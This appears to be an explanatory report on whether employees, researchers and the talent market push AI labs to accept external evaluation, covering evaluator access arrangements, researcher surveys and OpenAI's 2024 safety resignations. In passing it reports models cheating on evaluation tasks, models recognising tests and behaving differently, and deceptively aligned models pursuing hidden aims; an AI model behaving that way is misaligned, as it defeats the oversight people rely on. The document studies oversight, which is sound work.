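# Do Employees, Researchers and the Talent Market Push AI Labs to Accept Independent Scrutiny?

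## How could a lab's own people push it to accept outside scrutiny?

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude and was started in 2021 by people who left OpenAI; and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. Each lab tests its own models for dangerous abilities and faults, and reports much of this in a system card, a document usually released with the model. In an external evaluation, an organisation that the company does not own or manage tests a model or reviews the company's safety practices. Much of this evaluation has so far relied on voluntary agreements. The labs may have agreed partly because people they depend on, especially their researchers, wanted them to.

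A few evaluators come up often. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do on their own, and it has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Apollo Research (2024) says it focuses on "deceptively aligned" systems, meaning models that seem to share their developers' aims while pursuing others. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, studies how models behave, including when they manipulate people or slip out of control. The UK AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, is a government body that tests frontier models. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, OpenAI listed METR, Apollo Research, the company Pattern Labs and the British and American government institutes as outside testers it had worked with.

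### Grades of external evaluation

In the lightest form of outside scrutiny, an evaluator sends tasks to the finished model over an API, the connection that software developers use, and scores the responses. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol this way in June 2026, under a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI also let METR read the model's raw chain of thought (the working it writes out before it answers) and filled in a questionnaire. METR tried to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted the model's cheating as failure and more than 270 if it counted cheating as success, and METR considered neither figure robust. It still concluded, based partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, that the model could not fully automate AI research.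 OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the exercise as robust formal oversight. Evaluators may also have little time. METR (2026) had API access to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days in September.

A review of a risk report goes a step further, because the outsider checks the company's reasoning. A risk report is a lab's periodic written argument about how dangerous its models are and why it thinks the risk is acceptable. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) sets out its argument in numbered claims, one of which is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed one section for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal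 version of the report, so they could judge whether the evidence in it supported the conclusion but could not look for evidence Anthropic had left out. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but redacted nothing.

In the deepest form of scrutiny, the evaluator works inside the company. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from November 2026, describes one such arrangement. Transluce staff spend six weeks on site at OpenAI, studying its tests for deception, manipulation and similar faults. They can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI keeps for internal use, and can read selected test designs, safety documents and a large number of past transcripts. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on any request for more access and may ask for redactions. It covers computing and office costs but pays Transluce nothing else. Transluce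 writes the report but may not publish results about the internal-only models.

Working on site does not determine how much an evaluator can see. In September 2026, several labs promised "employee-like access", meaning access comparable to that of a lab's own staff. Transluce describes its pilot as "not comparable" to that. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that a METR team began receiving employee-like access in October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, with company equipment and workspace.

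The argument for giving evaluators deeper access is that tests of a finished model can miss some dangers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists three limitations of testing only the final version. A model may recognise that it is being tested (evaluation awareness), which makes its behaviour in the test a poorer guide to its behaviour elsewhere. A misaligned model could also do serious harm while the company is using it internally, long before release. Finally, many risks depend on the procedures around a model, including whether the company's monitoring covers every place the model runs and what people do when an alarm goes off. Employees know these procedures, but evaluators can't learn about them through an API.

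### What staff have to bargain with

The most obvious source of employees' influence is what they know about the lab. When METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025, it drew on unredacted internal documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. OpenAI has treated what its staff might tell an outsider as something to control. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that, under the terms of Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI, Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.

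Some staff are also hard to replace. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that the company asked outsiders to review its worst-case experiments on an open model, rather than repeat them, because the work needed infrastructure and expertise that few people outside the major labs have. If capable evaluators are that rare, capable replacements for a departing safety researcher are presumably rare too. But a lab that loses one well-known researcher may still have many junior applicants, so a small number of senior people probably hold the bargaining power.

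Staff can also leave. The usual terms for this come from economics. Hirschman (1970), in *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, distinguished two responses to an organisation in decline, leaving it (exit) and complaining in order to change it (voice). Adelman's *Listen Closely*, an essay on the book at fifty, opens with the exit of James Mattis, the American defence secretary, who disagreed profoundly with President Trump's foreign policy and eventually resigned over it.

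Exit and voice can strengthen or weaken each other. A complaint carries more weight from someone who could easily move to a rival. But the people who care most about a problem are often the first to leave, and then they are no longer in the meetings where managers decide. People who stay can also lose influence. Hirschman described American officials who opposed the Vietnam War from inside the government. Their colleagues treated them as official dissenters, listened politely, and learned to discount their predictable objections. An AI lab could treat a safety team the same way.

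Hirschman's two options, exit and voice, apply to people who already belong to an organization. A lab also has to worry about people who never join, such as a doctoral student who turns down an offer or an academic who won't take the lab's call. Refusing to join is easier than resigning because there is no stock to forfeit and no team to abandon. It is also much harder for anyone to see. A resignation has a date and often comes with a public statement, while a declined offer may leave no record, and the recruiter may never learn the reason.

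Staff can also bring in outside scrutiny without pressuring management. In the spring of 2026 METR carried out an embedded "red-teaming" exercise at Anthropic, attacking the company's defences to find weak points. A footnote in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) records that an Anthropic staff member initiated the collaboration. Such cases may be common, because METR's staff and AI company employees know each other well. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges sees these ties as a reason to doubt METR's independence, but they also plausibly give lab staff a way to encourage scrutiny that would leave few public traces.

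### The causal chain and where it can break

Staff pressure can lead a lab to bring in an outside evaluator only if four things happen in order. Staff must prefer outside scrutiny, management must learn of that preference, ignoring it must hurt the company in some way, and outside evaluation must be the least burdensome response that would satisfy the people complaining.

An employee who is frightened by the pace of AI development may want a slowdown, a bigger internal safety team or a law rather than outside scrutiny, and may regard visiting evaluators as a distraction. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. A safety researcher who agrees with her could reasonably ask the company to publish its evidence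 before it brings in auditors.

Management may not hear employees' concerns. Employees keep quiet when they expect complaints to hurt their careers, and former employees may have signed contracts with a non-disparagement clause, which forbids them to criticise the company. Refusals to join are even less visible. Even if management hears the concerns, it may be able to ignore them with little consequence. If people who care about scrutiny leave and are replaced by people who care less, the company faces less internal pressure than before.

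Finally, management has to compare three losses. Suppose *L* is the company's loss from ignoring the staff, including lost people, delays and bad publicity. *E* is its loss from admitting evaluators, including staff time, exposed secrets and unwelcome findings. *A* is the smallest loss from any other step that would calm the staff. A management that weighs only these losses admits the evaluators when *E* is smaller than both *L* and *A*.

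But *A* is often small. A company can set up an internal safety committee, open a hotline for concerns, give the safety team more computing power or raise its pay. Each of these steps keeps the company's secrets from outsiders, and each may be enough for staff whose complaint was that nobody listened. Internal bodies can also support outside scrutiny instead of replacing it. In the OpenAI pilot, the evaluator, Transluce, can appeal to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board if there is a dispute over access, and the committee receives the unredacted findings.

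A company can also lower *E* by choosing a lighter evaluation or keeping control over what is published. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted. Such an arrangement might satisfy staff who mainly wanted a second opinion inside the company, but it would be less likely to satisfy those who wanted the public to be able to check the company.

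*E* may also be below zero, which is the most awkward possibility for any account of staff power. OpenAI says it uses outside assessors to guard against blind spots, validate its safety claims and build trust. Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything, so it lets outsiders look and report. Neither company mentions pressure from employees. That proves little, since few companies would advertise it, but the benefits they list are real. Some evaluators are close to being free help. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, is another of OpenAI's embedded assessors. The main audience for its findings is OpenAI's own researchers, and to Mowshowitz the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. Even without pressure from staff, a lab would want such help, and it might also want outside assessors if it cares about its standing as a legitimate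 member of the research community.

### Four tests

Outsiders can't see how a lab's managers make decisions, so they mostly have to infer whether staff caused a concession. Four questions help them do this.

Timing can rule out staff pressure as the cause of a lab's concession more easily than it can confirm it. OpenAI dates its support for independent testing before release to the launch of GPT-4 in March 2023, so the safety staff who left in 2024 cannot have started the practice by leaving. The founders of Anthropic had left about two years before that launch, so the timing does not rule out their exit as a cause, or less public pressure from inside the company. Concessions made in September 2026 are hard to attribute because they had many possible causes. Cotra describes a run of incidents in which models misbehaved, an apparent acceleration in AI progress, and industry leaders calling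 for a slower pace. Companies also signed a White House accord that included a pledge on outside evaluators, and OpenAI promised embedded evaluators in response to a similar promise from Anthropic.

If a company gives in to a demand from its staff, it should grant something close to what they asked for. If staff asked for a public audit and got a hotline, either the pressure was weak or the company chose the hotline as an easier way to relieve it. Checking this requires a record of the original request. A company's own promise is a poor substitute because the company chose the wording, though companies can fall short of their promises too. On September 12, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged embedded evaluators with employee-level access. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but judged that they did not meet the pledge,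 while allowing that they might be a step towards meeting it.

How long a lab's acceptance of outside scrutiny lasts depends partly on the terms of the agreement. In the pilot behind its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR let each company withdraw silently at any point before the company approved the release of its non-public information. Gyges objects that METR has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic cannot revoke. The same is true of most voluntary arrangements, so a concession lasts only as long as the company's reasons for it. If the reason was staff pressure, access should shrink when the pressure fades, but embedded evaluation is too recent for anyone to have seen whether it does.

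Labs under less pressure from their staff are the nearest thing to a control group for testing whether that pressure matters. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's pilot in early 2026 and gave access to their most capable internal models. If staff pressure differed among the four, it is a poor explanation for their shared decision, and a common motive, such as worry about regulation or a wish to keep up with one another, is a better one. However, this comparison could understate the influence of staff, because the companies recruit from the same small pool of researchers. A lab with contented staff may admit evaluators because it has watched a rival lose researchers or hopes to hire them, and it would then appear to be acting under no pressure.

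## Do AI researchers and lab staff want third-party audits?

Staff will press a lab to accept third-party audits only if they want them, but no published survey seems to have asked a random sample of lab employees about audits. Existing surveys cover other people, or small, hand-picked groups of lab staff. It is easy to read too much into their results because the phrase "AI researchers" merges three populations.

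Safety staff are probably the smallest group. They study, test or reduce the risks of their employer's models, and they see outside evaluators as peers and sometimes as allies in internal arguments. Other lab employees train the models and build and sell products, so a delayed release holds up their work. Machine-learning researchers in the wider field mostly work at universities or other companies. An audit of OpenAI doesn't burden them, and they influence a lab mainly as possible recruits and as judges of its research.

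### Machine-learning researchers at large

In the most recent result, reported in November by Sandle (2026) in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, more than half of the researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI. This does not measure support for audits, which someone who wants development to continue may welcome as the milder alternative.

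In March 2026, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues published *What are AI researchers worried about?*, a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers that they believe is the largest yet. They wanted to know whether technology companies' priorities, and a public debate dominated by a few powerful voices, reflected researchers' opinions. If the 4,000 were a random sample, the margin of error on any percentage would be about 1.5 points. But a large sample doesn't correct for who chose to reply, and even a perfect survey of the whole field would reveal little about the staff of a handful of companies.

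Some evidence suggests that industry and academic researchers answer differently when a rule would affect AI companies. Tech Brew (2025) described a survey in which 25% of respondents working in the AI industry would let companies train models on any publicly available data, compared with 20% of the British public. Academics who study AI sided with the public, and were even more likely to want companies to get explicit permission from the original creators. The five-point gap is small, but we would expect it if people are more relaxed about practices their employers depend on. The same could be true of audits.

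In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), interviewers asked researchers about "red lines", fixed limits that AI development must not cross. Participants who were sceptical of such limits often preferred transparency. Five clearly did, in many cases without being asked about it directly, and one said: "I'd rather see mandatory reporting and monitoring than hard red lines." Common suggestions were mandatory reports on how far a lab had automated its own research and more visibility into the models it uses internally.

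An opinion that someone volunteers is better evidence than one they select from a list, but five people are very few. A reporting rule can also leave the company to describe itself, whereas an audit requires someone else to check.

Older evidence on trust weakly suggests that AI researchers favour outside checks. In a 2019 survey, 524 researchers who had published at the top machine-learning conferences reported high trust in scientific and international organisations to shape AI, but only moderate trust in most Western technology companies. A strong majority also thought AI safety research should be a priority. However, researchers with moderate trust in a company could either want it audited or think audits unnecessary.

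### The 98% figure

The most direct evidence on audits is a survey from the spring of 2023, shortly after the release of GPT-4. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, invited 92 experts from labs, universities and civil society, and 51 responded (55.4%). They rated 50 statements about what "AGI labs" should do, where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. One statement was "AGI labs should commission third-party model audits before deploying powerful models." Forty-three people strongly agreed, seven somewhat agreed and one somewhat disagreed, so 98% were in favour.

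Twenty-five of the 51 respondents worked at labs. Of these, 24 supported audits and one disagreed, while all 26 of the others supported them. These counts are inferred from the average scores that Schuett and colleagues report for each sector, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The lab average for this statement was 1.80, with a standard error of 0.13. Given the overall totals, the only split of 25 answers that produces both figures is 22 who strongly agreed, two who somewhat agreed and one who somewhat disagreed.

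These 25 people were not typical lab employees. Schuett and colleagues chose experts for their knowledge of AGI safety and governance, and for their availability and willingness to take part. Of the 33 participants who agreed to be named, twelve listed a lab as their employer, eleven at Google DeepMind and one at Anthropic. Of the three populations, the lab respondents belong mostly with safety staff, and their answers don't show what the labs' engineers and salespeople think.

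Lab respondents' answers to other statements suggest what kind of oversight they liked.

| Statement about what labs should do | Lab respondents | Academia | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission third-party model audits | 1.80 | 1.82 | 1.82 |
| Give independent researchers API access to released models | 1.38 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Let researchers from other labs scrutinise models before release | 1.22 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
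| Pause development if dangerous capabilities appear | 1.36 | 1.91 | 1.91 |
| Register large training runs with a state body | 0.87 | 1.64 | 1.00 |
| Notify a state body before release | 0.55 | 1.45 | 1.00 |

Lab respondents supported letting outside researchers examine models about as much as other respondents did, but were less supportive of pausing and of involving governments. The groups were small and none of the differences on individual statements was statistically significant, so the pattern may be due to chance. If it is real, lab experts may favor audits partly because an audit leaves the final decision with the company.

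The 98% is also less striking because respondents agreed on average with all 50 statements, and only 4.5% of the 2,285 ratings expressed disagreement. Schuett and colleagues suspect that the abstract wording contributed to this, and that more specific proposals would have had less support. The ranking of the statements is therefore more informative than the level of agreement, and model audits ranked third. Support was lower for audits of a lab's governance (86.5% of the 37 people who rated that statement) and for requiring labs to treat internal use of a model like a public release (77.8% of 36). Embedded evaluators are supposed to examine a lab's procedures and internal use of models, so the 98% for model audits probably overstates how many of these experts would have backed embedded evaluation in 2023.

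### What the people who did not answer could change

Forty-one of the 92 invited experts did not answer. If a share *q* of them would have supported model audits, then support among everyone invited was

(50 + 41*q*) / 92.

A majority of the invited experts supported audits, even if none of the non-respondents did. Support among everyone invited would be 98% if the non-respondents held the same views as the respondents, 88% if three-quarters of them supported audits, 77% if half did, and 54% if none did. A majority may not have strongly agreed, because the 43 people who did are only 47% of those invited. If lab staff replied at the same rate as everyone else, the 25 who responded were among about 45 invited, and at least 24 of those 45, or 53%, supported audits.

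The extreme versions of these cases seem unlikely. People skip surveys because they are busy, and few AI safety specialists would object to audits. The calculation also covers only the experts on the list, so it can't correct for how Schuett and colleagues chose them. They say their selection was probably biased towards people they knew. For judging what lab employees want, that is a much bigger problem than the 41 missing replies.

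People who attend an event on a topic can hold very different views from researchers in the field. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median audience member at a public event on AI risk at Harvard put the probability of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at around 50% before the talks. The median AI researcher answering a very similar question in 2023 gave 5%. Self-selection is one likely reason for the gap. The paper also lists small differences in wording and answer format, and more than two years of AI progress between the two polls.

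Recruiting more widely doesn't always produce a better sample. *Expert Survey* (2025), on research priorities in AI reliability and security, drew only 53 responses "despite extensive outreach". It warns that people may have forwarded the survey within their own networks, and suggests paying respondents next time.

### Agreement that costs nothing

The general public supports audits nearly as widely as the experts did. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* surveyed 1,690 American adults in June 2026 and found that 89% supported requiring companies to have their most powerful systems "reviewed by independent, third-party evaluators before deployment". The same share wanted companies to publish their safety test results. Most of these people have presumably never considered what an AI audit involves, and they give up nothing by agreeing. Given such broad public support, 98%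 among safety specialists is roughly what one would expect, and it is weak evidence of how hard any of them would push for audits.

It is also unclear what people are agreeing to. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out four levels of assurance that an audit might provide, covering a company's safety and security practices as well as its models. A respondent who said yes to third-party model audits in 2023 might have been picturing either a week of tests over an API or a team of inspectors working inside the company.

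*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports an experiment that shows how much such details can matter. AI researchers imagined working at a technology company ten years in the future and coming to believe that its largest model had subjective experience, then said whether they supported the project. Support was 56% among those who read a version with safeguards, 22% among those who read a version without them, and 54% in a control group given neither description.

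The control group answered almost as if they had read about the safeguards, which suggests that people assume the best when a question leaves out details. Each group had between 168 and 179 people, so the difference between 54% and 56% is too small to be meaningful. People asked about audits probably also imagine a competent auditor who finishes on time and leaks nothing.

In June 2026, AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* found that American voters' support for AI oversight ranged from 59% to 78% depending on how the oversight was described. Surveys of AI researchers have the same problem. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised AI Impacts, which ran the 2023 survey with the 5% median, for framing a question around human extinction. Support for audits would probably be higher if a question mentioned catastrophe and lower if it mentioned leaked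 secrets.

Schuett and colleagues mentioned neither, nor any delay or cost, and the median respondent spent 11 minutes on the whole survey. The lack of detail was reasonable because they wanted to find practices with broad support that others could then make concrete. But their result can't show whether a lab employee would accept a later launch or a smaller bonus in return for an audit.

### Why lab staff are hard to survey

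AIWI, a nonprofit that works on protections for employees in AI, has come closest to surveying the whole workforce. With Coventry University, it designed an anonymous survey open to any employee of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic or Meta. The listed topics include awareness of concerns that staff could raise, barriers to speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns, and channels for disclosure, but not audits. AIWI plans to publish a report.

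Because the survey is anonymous, AIWI has to check that respondents really work at a lab without learning who they are. It includes trivial questions that only an insider could answer, and looks for inconsistent or suspicious responses. Respondents needn't even name their employer. These precautions make honest answers more likely, but because the invitation is open, nobody knows how many employees saw the survey and ignored it. Without a response rate, a calculation like the one above is impossible. People with a grievance also have the most reason to take part. Petitions are even more selective, because only people who agree sign them, as 1,171 employees did with *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a call for tools to slow AI development.

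Companies can also obstruct surveys of their staff. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that one AI company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over a campaign that asked the company's employees whether they would support internal whistleblower channels. The risk of legal threats may lead pollsters to survey academics instead.

Employees may not be candid even when a survey reaches them. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) discusses two reasons staff might not be candid with outside reviewers. Groups can become less honest when they share a reward, such as a product launch or a rise in the company's value, and some employees may worry about breaching confidentiality agreements. The paper recommends credibly anonymous surveys and interviews, and clear explanations of what staff may legally reveal.

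Fear could bias employees' answers about audits in either direction. At a company that resists outside evaluators, a cautious employee might hide support for them. But Anthropic and OpenAI now publicly favour outside evaluation, so the safe answer there is to agree, and a company-run survey showing overwhelming support would be hard to interpret.

### What a decisive survey would ask

A good survey would start from a list of employees and sample safety staff separately from the rest. The researchers would put the same questions to a random sample of authors from the main machine-learning conferences. They would report how many people they invited from each group, and offer a larger payment to some of those who did not reply the first time, to see whether reluctant respondents think differently. To verify employment without attaching names to answers, they could check identities in one form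 and collect opinions in another, as Schuett and colleagues did.

The question should describe a specific audit. For example, an outside organisation spends six weeks inside the company, can use its internal models and read its safety documents, and publishes its findings without needing approval. Respondents would choose between releasing the next model on schedule without this audit and releasing it later with the audit. The researchers would randomly assign each respondent a delay of zero, two weeks or three months. The results would show how support falls as the delay grows, which is far more useful than a single percentage.

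A version about money would ask employees whether they would give up 1%, 5% or 10% of next year's pay for the company to accept the audit, much as economists measure what workers would give up for other job features. People can exaggerate their generosity in a hypothetical choice, but an employee who wouldn't give up even 1% in a survey is unlikely to resign over the issue. Another version should ask employees to choose between the audit and easier concessions the company might offer instead, such as more computing power for the safety team.

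Suppose, using invented numbers, that safety staff are 5% of the workforce, and that 95% of them would accept a two-month delay for an audit, compared with 30% of other employees. Then about a third of all employees would accept the delay. Management might face more discontent for admitting the auditors than for refusing them, though a survey of safety staff alone would have suggested the opposite.

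Researchers would also need to separate wanting an audit from being willing to act on it. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a forum post, proposes that lab researchers pledge to walk out once enough others have promised to do the same, starting with a survey. Its goal is a pause in AI development, but a conditional pledge would suit audits too. A survey could ask employees whether they would raise the matter with a manager, sign a public letter or look for another job if the company refused an audit, and then whether they would do so if a hundred colleagues went first. The researchers could also ask senior managers to guess the answers before seeing them. If the guesses were far off, staff opinion could hardly have driven the managers' decisions.

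## What did OpenAI change after its safety staff left in 2024?

An employee gives up far more by resigning than by answering a survey, so the 2024 departures from OpenAI are better evidence of how strongly safety staff felt. We can also use them to test whether a lab opens itself to outside scrutiny when such people leave. OpenAI made several changes that year, but most gave new duties to its own directors and staff.

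### The resignations of May 2024

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems smarter than any human. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time, and Jan Leike, a longtime safety researcher. OpenAI promised this work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute is the chip time needed to train and run models.

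*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen sources who said that the team never got close to that share and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. One source added that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and the bulk in the fourth. On the second reading, OpenAI had not yet broken its promise by May 2024, but the promise was so vague that the team could hardly hold the company to it.

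Five sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman and then took him back after a staff revolt. Sutskever, who had voted for the firing, lost his board seat and never returned to work, so the team lost the one member with enough standing to win arguments over compute. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start.

Sutskever announced his departure in mid-May 2024, saying he was confident that OpenAI would build AI that was "both safe and beneficial". Leike's last day was May 16, according to Editor & Publisher's *A former OpenAI leader says safety has taken a backseat*. He wrote on X the next day that he had disagreed with the leadership about its core priorities for some time, that his team had been "struggling for compute", and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI told the team's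 roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other work.

Leike asked for resources and different priorities, not outside auditors. He ended his posts by urging OpenAI's remaining employees to change the company's culture (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). A company could have satisfied people like him without accepting independent scrutiny.

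Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and wrote that safety work had to keep pace with each new model. They wanted more testing of models under development and less theoretical work on future ones. The dispute was therefore about what kind of safety research is useful as well as how much to spend on it. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argued that the best explanation for the team's end was that OpenAI no longer took catastrophic risk seriously.

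Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned in April, said he had lost trust in the ability of OpenAI's leadership to handle AGI responsibly. Kahn counted at least six safety researchers, besides Sutskever and Leike, who had left in recent months. By late August, nearly half of the company's AGI safety staff had left, according to Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024).

### A committee of the board

On May 28, eleven days after Leike's posts, OpenAI (2024) announced a Safety and Security Committee. Bret Taylor, who chaired both the committee and the board, led it with fellow directors Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman himself. The chief scientist and the heads of preparedness (the team that assesses catastrophic risks), safety systems, alignment science and security also sat on it. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board. Its first task was to review OpenAI's safety processes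 within 90 days.

The timing suggests that the resignations at least sped up the committee's creation. OpenAI did not mention them in its announcement, and instead cited the start of training for its next frontier model. The committee's original members included Altman, the chief executive, so he would help review his own company's safety. Fortune (2024) noted that his role could attract scrutiny given Leike's criticisms.

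Two more directors joined over the summer: Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, and Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University whose research covers AI safety. On August 8, OpenAI (2024) announced Kolter's appointment to the board and the committee.

OpenAI published the results of the review on September 16 in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). Kolter would chair an "independent Board oversight committee" whose other members were D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman. Morris (2024) reported in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI’s new safety board* that Altman was no longer a member. Company leaders would brief the committee on the safety evaluations of each major release. The committee, together with the full board, could delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with safety concerns.

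This gave the committee more authority than it had in May. But all four members were OpenAI directors, so the committee was independent of the company's managers but not of the company itself. It also relied on those managers for much of its information. The committee had reviewed the safety tests of a new model, o1, before OpenAI published the committee's recommendations, but outsiders learned only that the review had taken place. OpenAI published a summary of what it had adopted but did not promise to publish the committee's findings on particular models.

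### Channels for complaint

OpenAI also has an anonymous hotline, the Integrity Line, through which staff can raise concerns about AI safety or breaches of law and policy. OpenAI told a group of senators that it had introduced the line in March 2024, two months before Leike left. The line therefore can't have been a response to the May departures, though earlier unrest, including the fight over Altman's firing, could have prompted it.

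OpenAI also told the senators that its employee handbook prohibited retaliation against people who raised issues and made clear that they could report to any government agency. The company later published its policy on raising concerns, which lets outsiders read the rules but not see how the company applies them.

The quickest change concerned exit agreements that threatened departing employees' vested equity if they criticised the company. After the news site Vox reported on the terms in May, Altman said he was embarrassed and promised to fix them. OpenAI told the senators that it had voided the non-disparagement provisions for all current and former employees, notified those employees in May and written to them again in July. This change came closer than any other in 2024 to what former staff had asked for. It also required little of OpenAI, since it let former employees speak publicly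 but didn't give any evaluator access to a model.

If one former employee's account is right, staff had good reason to doubt that they could safely raise concerns through a channel OpenAI runs, or even with its directors. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI fired from its Superalignment team, gave the account in a podcast interview that Mowshowitz summarises in *OpenAI #8*. He said he wrote a memo about the company's weak security and shared it with the board after a serious security incident, and that human resources gave him a formal warning for sharing it. When OpenAI later fired him, it cited a leak of information in a document that he says contained nothing confidential. He says someone also told him that he would have received only a warning if not for the memo. OpenAI has denied that his security concerns led to his dismissal.

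### The senators' letters

Congress was pressing OpenAI during the same weeks. On July 22, Senators Brian Schatz, Ben Ray Luján, Peter Welch, Mark Warner and Angus King wrote to Altman about safety at the company. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered on July 31 with the assurances about the hotline, the handbook and the exit agreements. Senator Chuck Grassley sent a letter about non-disclosure agreements on August 1. The Office of Senator Warren (2024) sent a longer list of questions on August 8.

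Warren and Representative Lori Trahan, who signed the letter with her, asked how many reports the hotline had received, how many had reached the board, what had come of them, and whether OpenAI had penalised anyone for using it. They requested copies of the handbook and the messages to former employees, and asked whether the handbook or an employee's contract would prevail if the two conflicted. They also requested a flowchart of the review before a model's release, showing who could veto a launch and who could overrule the veto. They gave OpenAI until August 22 to respond.

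These questions were better designed than most public commentary to show whether the new channels had any effect. A hotline does little to check management if none of its reports reach the board, even if it protects callers' names well.

The overlap makes it hard to credit any one source of pressure. The board committee was already two months into its review when the senators' first letter arrived, so they cannot have caused the review, but they may have influenced its result. The senators also relied largely on evidence from people who had worked at OpenAI, including a whistleblowers' complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial regulator, and the "right to warn" letter, in which current and former lab employees sought protection for raising concerns. The staff who spoke out probably had more effect through Congress than through their resignations alone.

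### How little of it was external evaluation

OpenAI made one agreement in this period that fits the definition of external evaluation. In August 2024 it agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, research, test and evaluate its models, The Decoder reported the following month. OpenAI mentioned a similar agreement with the British institute in its September update.

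| Group | Measure | Who runs it, and whom it answers to | What it can stop | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal governance | Committee of May 2024 | Four directors, including Altman, and five employees; answers to the full board | Nothing, since it only recommends | OpenAI's summary of the recommendations it adopted |
| Internal governance | Committee of September 2024 | Four directors, without Altman; answers to the full board | A model release, until OpenAI deals with safety concerns | What OpenAI chooses to announce |
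| Channel for complaint | Integrity Line, March 2024 | OpenAI | Nothing | Little; members of Congress had to ask how many reports it received |
| Channel for complaint | Handbook and policy on raising concerns | OpenAI | Retaliation, if the company keeps its rules | The text of the policy |
| Channel for complaint | End of the non-disparagement terms, May 2024 | OpenAI | Nothing | Whatever former staff decide to say |
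| External evaluation | Agreements with the US and British institutes | Two government bodies | No release, as far as OpenAI's description goes | The institutes can study the models themselves |

Only the last row involves anyone from outside OpenAI. In the September update, OpenAI also said it would "explore more opportunities for independent testing" and was developing collaborations with third-party safety organisations, but it gave no evaluator's name, date or level of access. It also mentioned work with Los Alamos National Laboratory, but the aim of that work was to study how scientists could use AI safely in the laboratory, not to check OpenAI's safety practices.

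It is doubtful that even the agreement with the American institute was a concession to staff. OpenAI had said before August 8 that it was moving towards a deal to give the institute early access to its next model, and Warren asked whether the institute would be able to delay or halt a release. In September, OpenAI described the agreement as collaboration on research into emerging risks and standards, which does not suggest that the institute would have that power. Anthropic signed an agreement with the same institute at the same time, though it had not lost half its safety staff. A shared wish to stay on good terms with the government explains both agreements better than the resignations at OpenAI do.

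### Miles Brundage and the AGI Readiness team

Staff kept leaving after OpenAI set up the new committee. On October 23, five weeks after OpenAI published the results of the review, Miles Brundage announced that he was leaving after more than six years. He led the AGI Readiness team, which advised OpenAI on whether the company and the world were ready for much more capable AI. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI closed the team and moved its members to other teams.

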